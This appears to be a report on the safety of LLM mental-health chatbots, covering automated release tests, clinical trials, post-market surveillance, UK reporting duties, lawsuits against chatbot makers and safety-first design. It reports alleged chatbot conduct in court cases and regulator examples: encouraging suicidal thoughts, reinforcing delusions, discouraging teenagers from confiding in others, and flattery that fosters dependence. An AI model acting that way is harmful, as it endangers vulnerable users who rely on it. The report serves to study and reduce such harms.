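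These limits allow more failures than they appear to. An app that safely handled all 90 VERA-MH personas with some level of risk could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, or around 65 people among 2,000 at-risk users a week. If the judge catches only four harmful replies in five, the possible failure rate rises to about 4%. An app that passes the tests still needs the help button and human review of real conversations.

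The app's own personas should cover what the public tests leave out, including early psychosis, mania, eating disorders, repeated requests for reassurance and people writing in a second language. The maker should report results for each group separately, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

Two judge models, neither from the same family as the app's model, should score every conversation. Clinicians should then read every conversation that either judge marks as harmful, plus at least 100 randomly chosen conversations that both passed. If the judges' agreement with the clinicians falls below 0.70, or the judges miss more than one in ten harmful replies, clinicians should read all the conversations. All four of Bentley and colleagues' judges would have exceeded that limit on missed replies, so the maker should plan for clinicians to read a lot of conversations.

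When the app fails a test, engineers will fix the fault and test it again. The second test should use new messages that someone else has written and the engineers have not seen. Otherwise, the result may show only that the app now handles the particular messages it got wrong.

The clinical safety officer signs the release for one named combination of model, instructions, classifier and language. An engineer signs to confirm that users will get this version. An outside reviewer should see the test failures as well as the scores. The chief executive may hold back an approved release but should not be able to overrule the safety officer's refusal.

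The safety case already requires a full retest before any change to the model or the instructions. Changes to the classifier or the memory should also require one, even if they look like improvements. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the model had therapeutic instructions. The instructions raised the risk score in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37. More reasoning before each reply lowered the score in 21 of 30 pairs. Most of the changes in score were small, but one set of instructions worsened a model's score by six points.

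Belli and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one provider with VERA-MH at about $220 in May 2026, so a maker has little excuse for skipping the automated part of a retest. Clinicians' time costs far more, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut that first. The maker should also run the full set of tests every three months, even if it has changed nothing itself, because the short daily check for unannounced model changes could miss some. After any incident, a clinician should write new test messages based on what the user said, with identifying details removed, and the next version should have to pass those too.

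## What clinical trials have to show

A chatbot could pass every test before release and still not help its users. To find out whether it helps, researchers run a *randomised trial*, in which they randomly assign people to use the chatbot or receive something else. Random assignment makes the groups broadly alike at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. The strength of this evidence depends on choices the researchers made before the trial began.

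### Decisions that shape the result

Researchers often exclude people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts from trials because an untested product could harm them. The results then apply only to people at lower risk, but the excluded groups can still use the app once it is on general sale.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. A trial against a waiting list can show that a chatbot is better than nothing, but not whether the therapy itself helped, because the improvement could also come from daily reminders, attention or expecting to feel better. FDA's advisers doubted waiting lists too, and FDA's briefing for them notes that placebo responses are high in behavioural health studies. The briefing describes a control product that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic element. Such a control is hard to build for a chatbot, because an LLM that merely chats in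 a friendly way may itself help people. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to review the placebos and controls researchers have used so far.

A trial's length matters because people tend to join when they feel bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. A short trial also ends before dependence or relapse has time to appear.

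Researchers also choose what to measure. Participants rate their own symptoms on the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, but those who know they got the treatment may report milder symptoms. Ratings by an interviewer who does not know who was treated are stronger evidence. Some trials measure outcomes less directly related to health, such as how well therapy is delivered. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that Limbic's AI outperformed licensed therapists at delivering CBT in a trial of 227 people, each of whom had a single text session. A well-conducted session is a good sign, but one session cannot show whether anyone's depression improved.

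Finally, researchers decide how closely staff will monitor the conversations. Close monitoring is good for participants, but it becomes part of the treatment being tested.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States, generates its own replies based on therapy dialogues that its research team developed. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

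Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial in which a chatbot app prompted users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four. About 95% of them used it, for six hours on average. Almost three-quarters of the group were having no other treatment.

Dartmouth reports average reductions within the Therabot group of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. Therabot users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list on all three problems at both four and eight weeks, but the waiting-list group improved too. By week eight, depression scores had fallen by about 8 points with Therabot and about 4 without it, so roughly half of the 51% reduction would probably have happened without Therabot.

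Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, compares the results to those of outpatient therapy. The trial had no therapy group, so this comparison relies on studies of other patients. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length.

The research team also checked conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. Staff corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is a small number for a group that sent about 26,000 messages, but if the example app needed staff at the same rate per user, its 100,000 weekly users would require about 1,800 safety interventions and 1,500 corrections every week. These estimates assume the trial's figures cover all eight weeks, and would be higher if they cover a shorter period.

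The Therabot trial tested the chatbot together with a research team that monitored it. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that, without a clinician's oversight, such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis.

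### Trials with tougher comparisons

Makers of purpose-built chatbots should expect to be asked whether their product works better than ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. For three weeks, 44 adults used ChatMind, an app that helps people find small steps towards solving a problem. Another 60 used ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o, as if it were a therapy chatbot, and 43 received no intervention.

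Compared with no treatment, both chatbots improved scores on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, by 0.47 standard deviations (*d* = 0.47) for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale, and ChatMind was not significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure.

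This result weakens the case for charging for a specialist app, but it does not prove that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good. Kuta and colleagues sized the trial to detect a very large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for either. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, who confirmed their own sessions each week. The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

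A much larger trial, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomised 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores in the Kai group were about 2.2 points better than in the other two groups, on a scale from 0 to 21. Kai also beat the waiting list on depression by 2 points, but it did not beat group therapy, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. It had no effect on post-traumatic stress.

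A second paper, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), apparently covers the same trial, though it reports 977 participants. Average anxiety fell by 0.9 points in the Kai group but rose by 1.2 points in both the group-therapy and waiting-list groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. The students lived in a country in conflict, and Kai may have protected its users from some of the strain, which would be a real benefit. Among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% of the Kai group dropped below the threshold, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list.

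Group therapy did no better than a waiting list against anxiety, so it was a weak comparison for the chatbot Kai. Each group had about 20 members and met once a week, whereas Kai was always available. The trial cannot show that a chatbot would do better than a good individual therapist.

There are two other reasons for caution. Anat Shoshani, the lead author, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to ConsultantLive (2026). The researchers registered the trial on 12 May 2025, a month after they began collecting data. Registration is supposed to fix the outcomes in advance so that nobody can later pick the ones that turned out well.

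Results from an ordinary health service are less encouraging. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa, a self-help chatbot that predates the LLM products, among people waiting for NHS talking therapy in London. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with Wysa (2.62 points) as without it (2.59). The researchers screened 2,161 patients, but only 76 entered the trial and 30 of those dropped out of contact. With so few people left, the trial could have missed a useful effect. It is better evidence of how few patients on a real waiting list join a chatbot trial and stay in it.

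Other recent trials are too small to settle whether a chatbot works. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, split 60 Afghan women between GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen empathically, and a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in women whose language the chatbot matched more closely, but women who were already improving may have been easier to match. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, gave 45 students a mindfulness chatbot, a general chatbot or a web page. Students wrote more positively to the mindfulness chatbot over time, but Ye and colleagues say this does not establish clinical efficacy.

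### What pooling the trials adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials to get a more precise average. In November 2026, the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reported a small-to-medium benefit for depression (*d* = −0.40, from ten studies with 1,301 people) and essentially none for anxiety (*d* = −0.03, from eight studies with 1,161 people). In the Kai trial, by contrast, the clearest effect on symptoms was for anxiety. Results also varied considerably across the depression studies, so the average is a poor predictor of how well any one product will work.

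The benefits may not last. Suhas and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials and 3,477 people that found small improvements in depression and anxiety. These peaked at about eight weeks, and no substantial effect remained at three months. Kai's advantages persisted three months after treatment, but by then more than a third of the students had stopped answering.

Many of the pooled trials tested scripted chatbots. Kuta and colleagues note that a 2025 meta-analysis on young people included only three studies of chatbots that generate their replies. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October 2026 review of trials with students, covers scripted, generative and hybrid products used for one to 16 weeks. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*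 that few studies have compared scripted and LLM chatbots directly. The maker of an LLM app should therefore not present a pooled average as evidence for its own product.

### How seldom researchers look for harm

*A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* (Gaus et al., 2025) covered 132 studies published up to July 2025. Among studies of tools used directly by people seeking support, just 18% had a set procedure for spotting users in immediate danger, for example of harming themselves, and 16% checked whether the tool's replies could do harm.

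Suhas and colleagues count 114 client-facing studies, of which only 36 had human participants. Because most of the studies had no participants to protect, the figures do not show that four in five trials left their participants unprotected. The 36 studies are worrying for other reasons. Half had 42 participants or fewer, 26 had no control group, and 35 recruited people without a diagnosed disorder. Only 12 measured clinical outcomes.

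Even when researchers report on harm, what they find depends on how they look for it. Kuta and colleagues write that no safety incidents were reported, which may only mean that nobody volunteered one. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a 2026 pilot, an automated alert flagged 8% of participants. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none of these people needed a call. This is better than relying on participants to volunteer reports, but it detects only what they type into the chatbot.

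ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events in the Kai trial, and brief increases in distress in 4 of 336 Kai users and 5 of 331 people in group therapy. Yet the average anxiety score in group therapy rose by more than a point, so far more than five people in that group must have got worse, and the count of adverse events missed most of them.

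Therabot's 15 safety interventions don't show whether suicidal thoughts were more or less common among its users than among people on the waiting list. Staff learned of suicidal thoughts by reading messages to the chatbot, and people on the waiting list had no chatbot to write to.

To count harms fairly, researchers should ask participants in every group the same questions at the same times. The questions should cover suicidal thoughts, self-harm, hospital visits, unusual beliefs, sleep and withdrawal from other people. Researchers should also follow up with participants who quit, because some quit when they feel worse, and report how many people in each group deteriorated.

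### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a chatbot causes a serious event in a share *p* of its users. If *n* people use it independently, the chance that a trial sees no such event is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Researchers usually rule out values of *p* that would make zero events less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*, the rule of thumb used for the limits in the release tests. If none of 100 users has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For the 336 Kai users, the limit is about 0.9%, which is reassuring for a mild side effect but not for a suicide attempt.

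A trial needs about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of recording at least one event that affects 1 user in 1,000. That chance was about 29% for the Kai group and about 10% for the Therabot group.

People with depression attempt suicide without chatbots too, so an attempt during a trial does not show that the chatbot caused it. If 1 in 1,000 people in the control group attempt suicide and the chatbot doubles that rate, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No chatbot trial has come near that size. Most trials also exclude the people at highest risk, so the upper limits they put on risk do not apply to those people.

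### When results carry over

Models can change before a trial's results are published. Kuta and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT between November 2024 and February 2025. By the time the results appeared in April 2026, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to newer models. Waiting for a trial before every update would be impractical, but a maker that relies on an old trial indefinitely ends up selling a version that no trial has tested.

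Changing the model may affect an app's safety more than its benefits. ChatMind and ChatGPT work quite differently, yet they had similar effects on depression, perhaps because both got people to spend time putting a problem into words. Harm is more likely to depend on how a particular model answers a particular message. After changing the model and repeating the usual safety tests, a maker could reasonably treat the old trial as supporting evidence of benefit, but should confirm the benefit in a smaller study. If the app also gains memory, a voice or a new group of users, it needs a new trial.

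A company that offers a chatbot without the human supervision it had in a trial cannot claim the trial's safety record. In the Kai trial, licensed clinicians reviewed high-risk conversations in real time and could contact the student. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes a trial of the Chinese chatbot Emohaa in which human moderators monitored conversations.

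Trial results transfer least well to another company's chatbot. Other makers can cite Therabot's trial to show that an LLM can help people with depression, but not to show that their own chatbot helps them.

### What assessors ask for

In its briefing, FDA asks for well-controlled prospective trials with plans for monitoring safety and analysing the results. Researchers should specify in advance which outcomes they will measure, and the improvements should be large enough to matter to patients. FDA expects the length of a trial to suit the course of the illness and the claim on the label.

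In England, NICE's evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, revised in 2022, sets a higher standard of evidence for products that treat a condition than for those that only give health information. For treatment, NICE looks for a good study comparing the product with the care NHS patients would otherwise get, and for evidence that the product works in everyday use and is value for money. The framework guides NHS decisions, but meeting it is not a legal condition of sale. In 2023, NICE conditionally recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety while the NHS collected more evidence. None of these therapies was an LLM chatbot, and NHS practitioners support the patients who use them.

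A trial that could support the claim that the example app treats depression might look like this:

| Decision | Design |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with depression, including people with past self-harm or suicidal thoughts; anyone in immediate danger goes to human care but stays in the results |
| Groups | The app, a general-purpose chatbot, and usual care |
| Size | About 600 people per group |
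| Length | 12 weeks of use, with a follow-up at six months |
| Main outcome | PHQ-9, checked by interviewers who do not know who got what |
| Harms | The same questions every two weeks in all groups, including people who stop using the app |
| Supervision | The same clinical cover as the released app; staff record any extra intervention as a failure of the app |
| Oversight | An independent board that can stop the trial |

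A trial comparing a mental-health chatbot with a general-purpose one needs about 600 people per group, because the advantage is likely to be small. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 390 people per group, and recruiting 600 allows for a third dropping out. Even then, 600 users of the mental-health chatbot would give only a 45% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000.

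## Monitoring harm after release and answering for it in court

A harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 could easily go undetected in a clinical trial, but it would affect about 100 of the example app's weekly users. A maker finds such harms through *post-market surveillance*, the collection and review of safety data once a product is in use. A regulator or court can later use the same records to see what the maker knew and what it did about it.

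### What to log

The example app should store the model, instructions, classifier and memory settings used in each conversation. Otherwise the maker cannot tell which version produced a harmful reply. It should also log every crisis alert, the user's answer to the direct question about suicide, how long a clinician took to respond, and every failed attempt to reach help.

Some harms build up without triggering an alert, so the maker should also watch for changes in how someone uses the app, such as several nights of long sessions after midnight. This pattern is a good reason for the app to ask about sleep, though it does not prove harm.

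### Sampling conversations without needless intrusion

A purely random sample contains few missed crises. In the earlier calculation with 0.15% of users at risk, the detector misses 15 at-risk people a week among the nearly 99,000 users it does not flag. If clinicians read the conversations of 500 unflagged users each week, they would find a missed case about once every 13 weeks. If 2% of users were at risk, they would find about one a week.

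The check on the therapy app Ash suggests a better plan, in which a second model scores every unflagged conversation and clinicians read the 300 most worrying, plus another 200 chosen at random. The random sample is still necessary because it can reveal cases that both models miss. Finding the same number of cases through random sampling alone would expose far more ordinary conversations to staff.

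Reviewers should see conversations without names or contact details, and only a clinician handling a live alert should be able to identify the user. The maker should record who opened each conversation and explain the reviews on the consent screen. It could let users opt out of the random sample, but not out of reviews that follow an alert.

### Reports from users and families

A report button beside each reply should let users describe a problem in their own words, without asking them to classify the harm. Families need a separate way to report because they may notice a problem first and have no account. If a man's sister writes that he has stopped sleeping, staff can accept her report without confirming that he uses the app or revealing what he wrote. Someone should read these reports seven days a week.

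### When to suspend a feature

The maker should set its triggers before release, when nobody is yet defending a popular feature. These would suit the example app:

| What the maker learns | What it does at once |
|---|---|
| The help button fails in one country | Shows a backup number and starts no new exercises there until the button works |
| The app may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Preserves the records and suspends the feature involved, unless the safety officer can rule it out that day |
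| Saved notes record users' suspicions as facts | Turns memory off for everyone |
| Clinicians find twice as many missed crises as the safety case assumes | Returns to the previous version |
| The supplier has changed the model without notice | Switches to a tested version, or stops new exercises until the tests are complete |

Anyone on call should be able to suspend a feature, but only the clinical safety officer should be able to restart it. A sudden suspension may distress users who rely on the app, so the maker should tell them why it happened and keep crisis help running.

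### Rechecking after a model update

Release tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. To find others, the maker can give the new version to some users, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two over the same days.

Starting with a few hundred users, as in the safety case, reveals little about rare events. At the earlier rate of 1,134 alerts a week per 100,000 users, 300 users would produce three or four alerts a week, and a working detector would produce none in about one week in thirty. The next group therefore needs to be larger. 5,000 users would produce about 57 alerts a week, and a working detector would produce fewer than 42 by chance in only about one week in fifty.

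The maker should set a lower limit on alerts as well as an upper one, because a fall in alerts is easy to mistake for an improvement. It should also keep the old version available for several weeks, and its contract with the model's supplier has to allow this.

### Reporting duties in the United Kingdom

Makers of medical devices in Great Britain must by law monitor their products and report serious incidents. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) explains that stricter rules took effect on 16 June 2025. They apply even to class I devices.

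A maker must report an incident if the device may have contributed to it and it led, or could have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The maker usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and two days for a serious threat to public health.

Software usually causes harm indirectly, through what people do or fail to do after reading its output. MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents* gives examples of potentially reportable incidents. In one, an AI chatbot hallucinates and gives a user "unhelpful, inaccurate or inadequate advice". In another, a mental health tool does not alert a professional when a user's condition reaches a set threshold. In a third, which resembles the Ash user's private code, people on a peer-support platform write in symbols, and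 the software meant to intercept harmful messages misses them. The regulator's 2025 report adds therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions.

Disclaimers do not remove the duty. One of the MHRA's examples is a triage tool that misses a diagnosis when someone uses it in a way its disclaimer warns against.

Suppose the example app is a device and treats the woman's sentence about her missed deadline as ordinary exercise material. If she then attempts suicide, the maker has to report it. The maker would probably also have to report the error if a friend stepped in before she came to harm, because the rules cover harm that could have happened. It is less clear how the maker should treat missed statements that clinicians find in a weekly sample, when nobody knows what happened next. The maker could ask the MHRA to accept periodic summary reports, which the guidance allows for some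 serious incidents.

After the first report, the maker has to investigate and submit a final report with the root cause and any corrective action. It must also send a *trend report* if the frequency or severity of incidents rises significantly above thresholds it set in advance. These trends can include events that the maker would not have to report individually. Under the guidance, makers should also monitor social media and app-store reviews.

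### Why people do not report harm

These duties help only if the maker hears about the harm. For a study that the MHRA published in November 2025, the research firm Woodnewton spoke to 131 adults (93 of them with a diagnosed mental health condition), 39 teenagers and 30 professionals, such as family doctors, therapists and social workers.

Many users did not think that mental-health apps posed any risk, and said they would stop using one that did not work. Most would not report harm even if they suspected it, because they did not know how, expected reporting to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. If a professional had recommended the app, however, they would tell that person.

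Few users had heard of Yellow Card, the MHRA's public scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices. None of the participants, including the professionals, thought unprompted of using it to report harm from an app. Reporting also brings no treatment or compensation, and Woodnewton compares it to giving blood.

This study collected opinions in small groups, so it cannot show what share of harm goes unreported, but it suggests that a low number of complaints is poor evidence of safety. Participants proposed a short explanation of the risks at sign-up, regular check-ins on whether the app is causing problems, and a single channel for praise and complaints that links to Yellow Card. The MHRA has since edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that the scheme accepts reports about digital mental health products.

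### Products outside device law

US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days. Makers in the TEMPO pilot also report to the FDA periodically. Companies whose chatbots fall outside device law have no equivalent duty. California's annual reports on companion chatbots will include the number of crisis referrals but not injuries.

Britain has a similar gap. Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance for people using mental health apps* notes that wellbeing products may not have been through the same checks as medical devices. If the example app claims to treat depression, its maker must tell a regulator about a death the app may have helped cause, but the maker may not have to tell anyone if the app claims only to support wellbeing.

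### What each legal claim must prove

The details differ between US states, but most suits use some of these claims:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, under strict product liability | The chatbot is a product, its design was defective, and the defect was a substantial cause of the harm; carelessness need not be shown | Whether a program that writes text is a product, and whether a safer design was practical |
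| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, and an adequate warning would have prevented the harm | Someone in crisis may ignore a warning |
| Negligence | The maker owed a duty of care, was not reasonably careful, and so caused the harm | Whether the duty includes preventing a user's suicide or violence |
| Deceptive practice | The maker's statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | Whether a promise of safety was false or merely vague |

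A *wrongful death* suit lets relatives bring such claims after someone has died. Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which can end another party's responsibility, though there are exceptions. Clinical evidence also rarely separates the effects of a chatbot from those of an existing illness. A state suing for deception, however, can often win without proving that the chatbot injured anyone.

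The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly cover software and medically recognised psychological harm. If a company does not disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024, at age 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to his death. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

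In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and held that the app could count as a product where a claim concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* describes the point as established, which overstates an early ruling by one trial judge that binds no other court.

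The companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The terms are undisclosed, and no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

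Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

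OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death in November 2025. It said that he had broken its terms of use, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Even if that count is right, repeated referrals may do little for someone who keeps declining them.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The shared allegations include reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle common questions before trial, but each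 claimant still has to prove what happened in their own case.

In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No court finding against OpenAI in *Raine* had been reported by early December 2026.

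### Suits by governments

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In September, a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. Later that month, the state asked for an order to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors or developing models without outside safeguards. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the suit accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence.

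On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share lawyers and much of their text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent.

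The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and assists with suicide. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents or friends (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that its teen version has extra safeguards, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. An average is poor evidence about the few who use it for hours, and most of these allegations concern them. The suits are too recent to have produced findings on the allegations.

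British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September over a school shooting in February. The case concerns violence, but it raises the same question as a suicide does: whether to alert others. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about the shooter's messages, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. It also says that OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

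In suits over a different shooting, at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. If courts accept that argument, claimants could not claim strict product liability but could still argue negligence.

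### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measure and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting wrongdoing.

The FTC's 2026 investigation is different because it concerns possible breaches of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported the demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of her account, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), dates them to 14 October. Citing an unnamed source, it says each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify. The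 published descriptions do not single out mental health, and a demand for documents is not a finding that a company broke the law.

### Design choices under attack and the records to keep

The *Garcia* ruling gave claimants a reason to attack a chatbot's design instead of its words. These are the main choices they criticise, with the records that would help a developer answer:

| Criticism | Useful records |
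|---|---|
| Flattery and imitation of human emotion keep people engaged and dependent | Sycophancy tests for each version, and the reasons for the chatbot's tone |
| The chatbot continued a dangerous conversation | The alternatives considered, how each performed in tests, and the alerts and replies in that conversation |
| The company released models without enough safety testing | Dated test plans, every failure, and the safety officer's decision |
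| Children could use it despite the age limit | How often the age checks failed, and what the company changed |
| Marketing promised safety | The evidence for each claim on the day of publication |
| Staff saw a danger and told nobody | The alert policy, the reviewer's notes and the time of each decision |

These records can also help the claimant. A hazard log would damage the company's defence if it rated a risk as unacceptable and showed that the company did nothing about it for six months. A company may therefore be tempted to record less, but then it could not show that it had acted carefully. Once a US company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for deleting any.

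The maker of the example app could keep version histories, test results and records of safety decisions for years, but delete ordinary conversations after a short, published period, because keeping them all forever would expose users who were never harmed. It could preserve unchanged any conversations connected with an incident. It should also decide in advance who may see a user's conversations after the user dies, and explain this at sign-up.

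## How developers justify putting safety first

Careful records help a company defend itself in court, but they do not give it a reason to accept fewer users, higher costs or a later launch. In practice, safety-first design combines some or all of six choices, each with a drawback.

| Choice | What the developer does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Offers a few exercises for stated problems | People with other problems have to go elsewhere |
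| Limits on generated text | Has staff write the replies, or has software check each one | The chatbot understands less, or replies more slowly |
| Clinician oversight | Pays clinicians to answer alerts and step in | Salaries grow with the number of users, and conversations are less private |
| Limits on engagement features | Caps messages and encourages breaks | Less use and less revenue; a lonely user may lose company on a bad night |
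| Exclusion of some users | Turns away people at high risk | Those most in need get least, and some will hide their history |
| Delay until evidence exists | Waits for trial results before launch | The company may run out of money, and people go without help meanwhile |

Woebot Health has measured one of these drawbacks. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 study in which researchers gave 160 adults either the scripted Woebot or a version with some AI-generated replies. Users said the generative version described their problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted one. Yet satisfaction was similar after two weeks, and the scripted group had more sessions.

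In the generative version, software screened every message before the model received it and every reply before the user saw it. Staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. But replies that follow these rules can still be poor. When one user said only that they were hungover, the app replied that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". The trial also excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year, so it provides little evidence about how well the controls work for the users who most need them.

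Limits on engagement are harder to justify to investors because these apps already lose most of their users. Only 4% of people still use a mental-health app 15 days after downloading it, according to a figure Hepburn cites.

### Four products compared

Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, deliberately chose scripted replies. In an essay from about 2023, Woebot Health said that its writers composed, and its clinicians reviewed, everything Woebot told users. The company argued that systems based mainly on rules suited health care better than LLMs, which can invent facts. In July 2023 it reported getting its best results when an LLM interpreted the user's message and Woebot answered with a reply written by people.

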